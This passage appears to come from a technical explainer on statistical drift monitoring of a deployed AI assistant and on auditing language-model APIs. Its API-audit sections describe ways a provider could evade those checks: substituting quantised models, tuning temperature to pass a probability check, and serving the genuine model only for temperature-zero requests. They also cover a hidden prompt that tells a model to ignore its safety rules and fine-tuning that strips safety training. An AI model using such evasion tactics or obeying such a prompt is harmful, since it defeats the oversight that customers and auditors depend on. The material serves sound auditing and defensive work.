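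Responses from the same day may also have something in common, such as a news event that prompts unusual questions. Suppose the true failure rate averages 4% but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard error is 1.3 points if all 500 reference responses come from a single day, but 0.9 points if the company grades 20 from each of 25 days. Spreading the sample over more days improves the reference without extra grading.

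Day-to-day variation also makes the daily counts more variable than the binomial distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true daily rate, the variance of the count is

$$np(1-p) + n(n-1)\sigma_b^2$$

For the assistant, the variance is 15.4 + 16.0, so the standard deviation is 5.6 failures instead of 3.9. The alarm threshold of 28 failures is now only about two standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal approximation, false alarms occur on one day in 50, compared with one in 294 without the extra variation. If the daily rates are normally distributed, the true figure is closer to one in 36, because the counts have a longer upper tail than the approximation assumes.

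Grading more responses makes the problem worse. With 4,000 a day, the three-sigma limit falls to 4.9%, but the true rate still varies by one percentage point, so the chart gives a false alarm on nearly one day in five.

*A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart with Parameters Estimated* describes a circuit-board factory that inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. In Phase I, 23 of 25 days fell outside the control limits. The engineers could find no assignable cause for any of them, and deleting those days would have left only two days of data.

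### Laney's correction

The engineers used a chart that the statistician David Laney published in 2002. In his talk *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, Laney (2006) explained that the usual chart for failure rates gives too many false alarms when the underlying rate changes over time. His correction measures how much the daily rates actually vary and scales the control limits to match.

The company first expresses each day's failure rate $p_i$ as a distance from the overall rate $\bar p$, in binomial standard deviations:

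$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_i}}$$

It then averages the absolute differences between consecutive values of $z_i$ and divides by 1.128, which is the average absolute difference between two independent standard normal values. The result, $\sigma_z$, is about 1 if the binomial distribution describes the data well. The upper limit is

$$\bar p + 3\,\sigma_z\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_i}$$

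With the assistant's day-to-day variation, $\sigma_z$ is about 1.43, so the chart raises an alarm at 33 failures. False alarms fall to about one every 250 days, close to the intended rate, but the chance of an alarm on a day at the doubled rate also falls, from about 75% to 46%.

Laney says that his chart is identical to the ordinary one when the data are purely binomial, but this is true only if the company knows $\sigma_z$. In the 2023 simulations, where $\sigma_z$ had to be estimated, Laney's chart needed about 5,000 reference samples to perform consistently on binomial data, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary chart. Its limits were also too wide in some cases. Goedhart and Woodall, cited in the same study, found that the method works badly when sample sizes vary a lot, though this wouldn't affect a company that grades 400 responses every day.

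The correction can also fail if neighbouring days resemble each other (autocorrelation). When an unusual topic stays popular for a week, for example, consecutive days differ little, and a method based on their differences underestimates the variation. If the true rates on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, $\sigma_z$ comes out at about 1.10 instead of 1.43. The alarm threshold is then 29 failures, and a false alarm occurs about one day in 50. These false alarms also tend to cluster, which staff could easily mistake for confirmation of a real fault.

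Little research exists on guaranteed limits for such data, according to Does and colleagues. *Guaranteed conditional ARL performance* extends the bootstrap approach to series in which each value depends partly on the one before. A simpler option for the assistant is to resample whole days instead of single responses, or whole weeks if neighbouring days are similar. This preserves the similarity between responses within each block, but a month contains only four weeks, so the company would need a much longer reference period to resample by week.

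Laney's chart treats all the extra variation as normal, whatever its cause. In the circuit-board factory, the engineers had looked for causes first. If the company finds that its daily swings come from the prompt mix, a conditional reference can account for them and keep the limits narrower. If the swings come from a search tool that fails every few days, widening the limits would hide a fixable fault.

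## Checking repeatedly and on many measures against one reference

Most companies monitor more than a failure rate. They might also check the length of responses, the share of requests the assistant refuses and the mix of topics every day. Each check has a small chance of a false alarm even if the reference is right, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks.

If each of $k$ independent checks gives a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, the probability of at least one is

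$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

A test at the conventional 5% level, run once a day, has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days. Running it on 14 independent measures produces at least one false alarm on 51% of days. The assistant's three-sigma chart is much stricter, with a 0.34% chance of a false alarm each day, but its chance of at least one is still 26% over 90 days and 71% over a year.

Measures that move together, such as length and cost, cause false alarms on fewer days than unrelated measures would, but often two at a time. Staff shouldn't count the second alarm as independent evidence.

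Using more measures also increases the chance that at least one reference is wrong. With 500 reference responses, about one chart in ten raises a false alarm at least once every 12 days. If the company sets up 14 such charts from independent reference samples, there is a 77% chance that at least one raises false alarms that often.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 14 tests at or below 5%, the company runs each test at a significance level of 5%/14, or about 0.36%. This works however the measures are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

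Detection slows as more tests share the same 5%. The table shows this for the test of the assistant's failure rate, with a correct reference of 4%.

| Tests that share the 5% | Level of each test | Alarm at | Days at 8% that raise an alarm | Days at 6% that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure, one day | 5% | 24 failures | 95% | 53% |
| 14 measures, one day | 0.36% | 28 failures | 79% | 23% |
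| One measure, 90 days | 0.056% | 31 failures | 60% | 9% |
| 14 measures, 90 days | 0.004% | 34 failures | 38% | 3% |

Even the last row is tolerable for the doubling that the company fears, since an alarm comes after 2.6 days on average. But a rise to 6% takes about 37 days to trigger an alarm at the strictest limit, compared with two days at the loosest.

The correction also requires the company to know in advance how many tests it will run, which is impossible for a monitor with no set end date. The problem is greatest for large organisations. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a monitor for the hundreds of experiments that eBay runs at a time. They call a false alarm rate of 0.33% "barely acceptable", because it means about three needless alerts for every 1,000 experiments.

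### The population stability index

Many monitoring tools avoid significance levels altogether and apply a fixed threshold to a measure of distance. The population stability index (PSI) is a common choice. It comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether today's borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The monitor sorts values into $B$ bins and compares each bin's share today, $p_j$, with its share in the reference, $q_j$:

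$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The index is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the distributions, one in each direction, and is zero if all the shares match. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model. Some fields use 0.2 as the upper threshold, as *Metric Hub* (2026) does for medical data.

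These thresholds don't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The PSI of the assistant's prompt mix is 0.27 on a holiday when hard requests rise from a quarter of the total to half, which is high enough to suggest a rebuild. If the failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the PSI computed from the failed and acceptable shares is only 0.03. The failure rate would have to more than triple before the PSI reached 0.10.

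They also ignore sample size. When the shares are close, $\ln(p_j/q_j)$ is approximately $(p_j-q_j)/q_j$, so the index is approximately

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j}$$

Every term is positive, so chance differences can't cancel out, and they are larger in small samples. With $n$ current observations, $m$ reference observations and no real change, the index behaves roughly like

$$\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

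where $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-squared variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $B-1$. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, the average PSI under no change is therefore 0.18 for 50 observations, 0.09 for 100 and 0.02 for 400.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With ten equal bins and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 and in practically no samples of 200. When they introduced a shift with a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in more than half of samples of 50 and in 0.03% of samples of 500. The low rate in the larger samples is partly intended, since the threshold is meant to exclude shifts well below 0.25. But a bank with few borrowers would often rebuild its model over a shift that would almost never lead a larger bank to rebuild.

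In large samples, the thresholds almost never cause false alarms, but they miss many real changes. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) ran a million simulations at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 upwards, and chance alone never pushed the population stability index above 0.1. They also gave an example in which borrowers start in ten equal groups, then one group shrinks to 5% of the total and another grows to 15%. The index is then 0.055, which counts as no change, even though with 10,000 borrowers chance would produce a value above 0.0017 only 5% of the time.

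The choice of bins also affects the index. In another of their examples, the shares in the ten bins alternate between 5% and 15%, and the index is 0.275. If the bank merges neighbouring bins in pairs, each merged bin holds 20%, as in the reference, and the index falls to zero. An empty bin makes the index infinite unless the software treats that case separately.

A company can correct for sample size by taking the PSI threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For 400 responses a day, a reference sample of 12,000 and ten bins, the 5% threshold is 0.044. Nie and colleagues set their thresholds this way. Their reference is known exactly, because the software should spread users evenly over 100 buckets, but they treat it as a sample of limited size. Treating it as the same size as the current sample doubled the threshold. The PSI then raised no alarms on 306 real experiments without a known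 fault, while a standard chi-squared test raised 31. The two statistics are nearly equal in samples as large as eBay's, so the higher threshold probably accounts for most of the difference.

### Why very large samples flag trivial differences

A threshold that shrinks as the sample grows brings back a problem that the fixed PSI thresholds avoid. Comparing distributions at a fixed significance level tests whether they are exactly equal, and they hardly ever are. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference, however small.

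du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers in the current sample, the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large about once in 670 samples. Few people would rebuild a credit model over half a percentage point. (The calculation treats the original 50% as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample of 100,000, the p-value is about 2.5%, which still fails a 5% test.)

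One solution is to measure the size of the difference separately from the evidence for it. du Pisanie and colleagues divide the change in each share by $\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}$, which doesn't depend on the sample size. They suggest acting when the weighted average exceeds 0.1. The shift in male customers scores 0.01 and the doubling of the assistant's failure rate scores 0.2.

Another option is to build a tolerance into the test. Suppose the company decides that a failure rate of up to 5% needs no response. It then calculates the three-sigma limit from 5% instead of 4%. With 4,000 responses a day, this raises the limit from 4.9% to 6.0%. With 400,000 responses a day, the limit rises from 4.1% to 5.1%, so a day at 4.2% no longer causes an alarm.

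Potgieter and colleagues develop this idea for data in several bins, with one tolerance for closer monitoring and a larger one for rebuilding the model. However, they recommend setting the tolerance at a multiple of the standard error, which removes much of the benefit. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal groups, the smaller tolerance is 15 borrowers in a group of 500, or 0.15 percentage points of the total. That percentage would be smaller in a larger sample. A tolerance that reflects harm should not depend on how many responses the company grades.

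### How often common detectors raise false alarms

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms for five detectors on a census dataset with about 30,000 records and 14 features. Singh simulated 30-day runs with one batch of 50 to 500 records a day, and repeated each run with five random seeds. PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. MMD and LSDD compare all the features jointly. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the day's batch from the reference, and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

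With no change in the data, the average number of days with an alarm was as follows.

| Batch size | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PSI raised no false alarms in batches of 300 or more records. Singh therefore recommends it only for batches of more than about 200, but the cutoff probably depends on the data. If an alarm on any of the 14 features makes a day an alarm day, the chi-squared approximation for evenly filled bins predicts about 7 such days at a batch size of 100, far fewer than the 29 observed. Features with rare values may explain the excess, since nearly empty bins can inflate the index.

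A detector that raises few false alarms is of little use if it also misses real changes. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, with batches of 200. KS flagged 90% of the days in the drift period, PSI 84%, LSDD 74%, adversarial validation 46% and MMD none.

The study drew its no-change batches from the reference data itself, so the reference was correct by construction. The results therefore measure sampling noise and can't show how the detectors behave when the reference is wrong. In that case, larger batches can make false alarms more common instead of rarer.

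The other limit is that Singh's paper is poor evidence about the effects of the Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables give identical counts with and without it for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. For KS, 14 independent tests at an uncorrected 5% should raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the reported figure is 0.4. KS raises fewer false alarms than its nominal rate when the data have few distinct values, which could explain some of the gap, but it also seems likely that the software applied a correction in both runs. MMD and LSDD make only one comparison a day, so they need no correction across features. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036, and reports no detection rates with the correction.

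### Tests that stay valid at every look

Statisticians have developed tests that a company can check as often as it likes. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them in terms of betting. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, so winning a lot is evidence against it.

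Suppose the claim is that the assistant fails at most 4% of the time. Let $z_i$ be 1 if response $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. After $t$ responses the wealth is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-0.04)\bigr)$$

where the bettor chooses the stake $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 25, before seeing response $i$. With a stake of 1.04, every failure doubles the wealth and every acceptable response reduces it by about 4%. At a failure rate of exactly 4%, the gains and losses balance. A sequence of this kind is called an e-process.

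The company raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the null hypothesis is true,

$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac1\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

If a bettor had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, stopping there would leave an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a game with no favourable bets. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) explains that the same bound follows from Markov's inequality for an e-value, a single number whose average is at most 1. Ville's inequality extends the bound to the whole path, so the 5% covers every time someone might look. This test therefore has at least a 95% chance of never giving a false alarm, whereas an ordinary chart will eventually give one.

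Betting can also monitor several measures at once with only a short extra delay. A bettor can split the initial wealth equally among 14 measures, and the total still obeys Ville's inequality. One measure must then multiply its share by 280 to bring the total to 20 on its own. If the failure rate doubles just as betting starts, the stake of 1.04 multiplies the wealth by 20 in about half a day and by 280 in a little under a day.

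Detection is much slower if the change comes late. On a normal day of 400 responses, the same stake cuts the bettor's wealth to about 0.5% of what it was. After ten normal days the bettor is nearly bankrupt, and if the failure rate then doubles, the alarm takes more than eight days. A CUSUM of the logarithms of the same multipliers avoids this delay by resetting, but with resets there is no longer a guarantee that it will probably never raise a false alarm. Alternatively, the bettor can stake nothing while recent results look normal.

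### A wrong reference makes the wealth grow

Ville's inequality assumes that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the company believes that its assistant normally fails at most 3% of the time, but the true rate is 4%. The bets are favourable even though the assistant hasn't changed. A bettor who has learned the true rate can make the wealth grow by a typical 87% a day, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 20 in about five days. Raising the threshold to 1,000 only delays the alarm to about day 11. The ordinary three-sigma chart with the same wrong reference gives a false alarm every 18 days.

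*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) proves that if a test uses an approximate null distribution, the probability of a false alarm by time $t$ is at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all the data so far. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For rates of 3% and 4%, it is about 0.41 after one day of 400 responses and 0.85 after a week. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the bound on the probability of a false alarm is therefore 46% after a day and about 90% after a week. The actual probability may be lower, but a bound of 90% is too weak to be useful.

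Making these tests faster can increase their dependence on the reference. Ville's inequality covers the worst case, so the actual false alarm rate may be well below 5%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes estimating a sharper threshold from independent runs under the null hypothesis. If those runs come from a misspecified reference, the threshold will also be wrong.

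### Monitoring against a fixed risk level

A company can test against a standard it chooses instead of estimating normal behaviour. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, replace the 4% in the wealth formula with a chosen risk level $\epsilon$. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ at every step. As long as this holds, the false alarm guarantee applies however the data change.

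In one experiment, Timans and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects and gradually mixed images of house numbers into its input. They monitored how often the system misjudged whether an image was an outlier, and set both the accepted risk and the permitted false alarm probability at 10%. A monitor that compared the average loss with 10% gave many false alarms. The betting methods kept the false alarm probability within the permitted 10% but took longer to detect real violations. On satellite images taken in later years than the training data, Timans and colleagues' wealth process was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee.

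For the assistant, the company might accept a failure rate of up to 6%. If the rate doubles from 4% to 8%, a well-chosen stake multiplies the wealth by 20 in a little over two days, provided that earlier losses haven't depleted it. As with any stipulated standard, a rise that stays below 6% will probably never raise an alarm. The false alarm guarantee also covers each test separately. Timans and colleagues, who monitor many possible settings of a system in parallel, warn that covering all of them at once requires a further correction.

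A fixed level doesn't remove measurement errors either. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of good responses, as in the earlier example, would make an assistant with a true failure rate of 4% appear to breach a 5% standard.

Human review can correct for this, but it is expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine many automatic labels with a few true ones. Their method compares a lower bound on the average risk since deployment with an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. Using both bounds accounts for sampling error in the reference as well as in the deployment data.

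*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, applies the method to a simulated assistant with a hallucination rate of 28% and a fixed threshold of 30%. Each week a language model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Over 50 weeks with no change in the assistant, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the threshold around week 18, but the monitor raised no alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. It was this slow even though its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. The monitor tracks the average since launch, and the low rates in the early weeks kept that average down long after the weekly rate had risen.

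## Comparing language-model outputs with a reference

The assistant's failure rate counts each response as either a pass or a failure. This makes the reference easy to describe but discards most of the text. Suppose the supplier quantises its model, storing the parameters with fewer bits to save money. If the failure rate rises from 4% to 4.3%, the company won't notice in 400 responses a day. The wording of the answers may have changed much more, and comparing the text could reveal this within a few hundred responses.

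The changes a company can detect depend on what it compares. It may compare whole completions (the text a model produces for a prompt), the probabilities a model gives to tokens (words or pieces of words), or scores for a behaviour such as toxicity. If the supplier adds a friendly closing line to every answer, comparing completions should reveal the change quickly, but toxicity scores will stay the same. If an update makes the assistant slightly ruder without changing how much its answers vary, toxicity scores are more likely to reveal it.

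Customers have reason to check a model's outputs, because suppliers don't always notice their own faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Whole completions

An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts to a supplier's model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether an API serves the model its supplier claims. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and tests whether both sets of completions could have come from the same distribution. The reference is the trusted copy's distribution over completions for each prompt.

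The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, let $y$ and $y'$ be two completions from the trusted copy, and $z$ and $z'$ two from the API. If $k$ is a measure of similarity, called a kernel, then

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

and the test averages this over the prompts. As the kernel, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two completions have the same token:

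$$k(y,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. This is closely related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ.

Suppose two completions from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average. If the API serves the same model, its completions also match each other, and the copy's, at 20 positions on average, so the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If the API serves a less varied model, its completions might match each other at 30 positions and the copy's at 22, so the MMD is 20 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 6. The auditor can test whether chance could explain a value of 6 by repeatedly shuffling the completions between the two samples and recomputing the MMD.

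Given enough samples, a kernel that counts only identical completions would detect any difference between two models. But long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a small sample might contain no matches. A kernel that counts the positions where two completions match gets some information from every pair, but it misses differences that don't change the average number of matches.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, on five open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia extracts. With 250 completions from each of the two models being compared and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text's origin. The test was much weaker at distinguishing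 models with 16-bit parameters from those with 32-bit parameters.

The test also detected fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it flagged the altered model more than half the time. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning for one purpose had measurably changed the model's answers on an unrelated task.

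### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models. They treated the published parameters at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as an acceptable reference, and flagged an endpoint only if its completions differed significantly from both. The test should therefore flag an honest provider using either precision no more often than the planned false-alarm rate, but the rule also makes real changes harder to detect. A single audit cost less than a dollar.

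The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Eight failed on the Wikipedia prompts, and three passed on those but failed on programming or general instruction prompts. Since Gao and colleagues used these extra prompts only for the two smallest models, they may have missed similar changes in the larger ones. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, as the paper discloses. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper's code and data are public.

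Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model had an MMD of 0.03 from the published parameters, about the same as the distance between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse. On the programming task, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences, partly because two models can fail the same task with different wrong answers.

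If a supplier keeps its parameters secret, the company has no trusted copy of the model. It can instead use completions it collected earlier from the API, as Gao and colleagues suggest. As with any fixed reference, the test will then miss a fault that was already there when the completions were collected.

### Token probabilities

A company that can run its own trusted copy of the model can get more information from each API call. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step test for measuring how typical an API's answer would be of that copy.

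1. The auditor takes 100 real user prompts and collects one answer to each from the API and 100 from the local copy.
2. The local copy scores every answer. At each position it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its own tokens. Predictable answers score low.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
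4. If both models are the same, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the auditor tests whether they are.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. If $s_1$ is the smallest of the $n$ shares and $s_n$ the largest, and $e_i = (i-0.5)/n$, it is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The values $e_i$ are $n$ evenly spaced points, so the statistic grows as the shares bunch together or shift toward one end. If a changed model's answers were slightly less predictable, raising the average share from 0.50 to 0.55, a test with 100 prompts would miss the change more than half the time.

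Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, giving each 100 API calls. They simulated a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, and averaged each test's power over every possible proportion of such requests. The tests were meant to give false alarms 5% of the time, so an average power of about 0.05 is no better than chance.

| Cheaper model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
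|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank-based test did better than MMD on 4-bit models, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test worked well on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Both did far better when the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. In that case, the rank-based test scored about 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD about 0.75 to 0.82.

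The two tests disagreed about one real provider's version of Mistral. The MMD test flagged it in every trial, the rank-based test in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every later character by one position, so texts that were otherwise alike no longer matched. Once they restored the space, the MMD test's alarm rate fell to 21%. Whether the original alarms were false depends on the purpose of the monitoring. The missing space is a real difference that could break software that reads the answers, but it isn't evidence of another model.

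The rank-based test has a corresponding weakness. It measures only how well the trusted copy predicts each answer, so a different model would pass if its answers were equally predictable.

### Narrowing the reference by fixing the seed

Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from deliberate randomness. A model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then draws a token at random, favoring those with higher logits. The same prompt can lead to many different answers, so a provider can change the model considerably and still produce text the original might have written. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this freedom by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws.

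Many systems choose a token by adding noise to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If token $i$ has logit $\ell_i$, and $g_i$ is its noise and $T$ the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

With a shared seed, the auditor knows every $g_i$. It runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and finds, at each position, the highest total, $z_{\max}$, and the total for the token the provider actually returned, $z_{\text{returned}}$. The score for that token is

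$$\delta = z_{\max} - z_{\text{returned}}$$

An honest provider will usually have a score of zero. Small differences can arise because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which varies with the server's hardware and how busy it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model processed the same input 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different outputs. Suppose the two highest totals are 5.20 and 5.19. A small rounding difference could swap them, which gives a score of 0.01. If the provider returns a token whose total is 4.10, the score is 1.10, and rounding is an unlikely explanation.

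When the two sides used the same model and settings, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The reference distribution is now one answer with a few possible variations, rather than all the answers the model might give. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest. This method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

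A fixed seed also makes the test harder to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simpler check of the average probability of the returned tokens, which doesn't use the seed. A provider with a quantised model could defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average was right. The shared-seed method still detected the quantised model, because to pass, the provider would have had to return the right token at nearly every position.

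The auditor still has to choose how much variation the reference should allow. To represent harmless variation, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different types of hardware. For one of their three models, this made the reference so broad that their standard score could no longer detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the hardware matched that of the reference, the score detected the rise within a few thousand tokens. An honest run using different software deviated about as much as the 8-bit working memory they wanted to detect. They left that setup out of the main reference and wrote that users must decide whether to accept such differences.

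To use this method, an auditor needs the model's parameters, the seed and the details of how the provider draws tokens. A customer of a closed model therefore can't use it, although the provider could use it to check its own servers. A customer of an open model doesn't need the seed if they request answers at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. But a dishonest provider could serve the correct model for those requests only.

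### Testing behaviour with a tolerance

None of these tests asks whether a change matters. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare scores for a chosen behaviour and let the user set a tolerance. A scoring function $B$ gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. If $P$ is the distribution of scores for the approved model and $P'$ the distribution for the current one, the hypotheses are

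$$H_0: D(P,P') \le \epsilon \qquad H_1: D(P,P') > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The distance $D$ is the largest difference in average value that any function $\phi$ from a certain family of neural networks can find between the two sets of scores:

$$D(P,P') = \sup_{\phi}\, E[\phi(b) - \phi(b')]$$

Here $b$ is the approved model's score on a prompt and $b'$ is the current model's. The values of $\phi$ must stay strictly between −1/2 and 1/2.

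The test is a betting game like those described earlier. Both models answer each prompt, and the bettor multiplies its wealth by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

The network $\phi$ learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the models, and the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, and so at most $e^\epsilon$. No bet is then favourable, so the wealth is an e-process and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

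Richter and colleagues first set $\epsilon$ to zero. They took three safety-trained models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and removed the safety training by fine-tuning on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each model during the process. They then compared toxicity scores. The test raised an alarm within 2,000 prompts in nearly 80% of runs on the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

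When each of the three models was compared with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each model had only 24 runs, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 4.2%, and a model with no false alarms could still have a true rate above 10%. The mathematical guarantee therefore supports the 5% limit more strongly than the experiment does.

### Setting the tolerance from harmless variation

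A distance of 0.01 between two sets of toxicity scores is hard to interpret by itself. To give $\epsilon$ a meaning, Richter and colleagues measured the distance produced by a change they considered harmless. They ran the same Llama model with two sets of sampling settings, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, more than doubling the maximum length and narrowing the choice of tokens. The estimated distance was 0.0038. The distance to a version trained to refuse fewer requests was 0.076, twenty times as large.

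They then fine-tuned the original on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and each group raised its average toxicity. With a tolerance near 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions in every run. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's distance from the original, the test flagged that version less often and eventually not at all. A tolerance of 0.076 would therefore let through the less-refusing model and any version closer to the original. One of the five, fine-tuned on tasks that included detecting stereotypes, was further away than that.

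The strong effect of a larger tolerance follows from the formula for the bettor's wealth. Over 100 prompts, a tolerance of 0.0038 divides the wealth by about 1.5, and a tolerance of 0.076 divides it by about 2,000. The bets have to make up for this reduction before the wealth can grow.

A second case uses translation quality, measured by BLEU, which scores similarity to a human translation. Here the harmless variation was adding a few example translations to the prompt, which raised a small Llama model's average from 0.168 to 0.177. The estimated distance, 0.0072, served as the tolerance. (It isn't directly comparable to toxicity tolerances such as 0.0038, which are on a different scale.) With the 0.0072 tolerance, the test nearly always needed no more than 100 prompts to distinguish Llama from Aya, a multilingual model that scored 0.297.

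The same method gave a very different tolerance for larger models. Adding examples raised the average score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave an estimated distance of 0.0604 as the tolerance. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, more than 50% above Llama without examples, but the test detected no difference between them in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The test worked as designed, because this change was about as large as the one Richter and colleagues had declared harmless. The distance ignores direction, so the test could also fail to flag an equally large decline.

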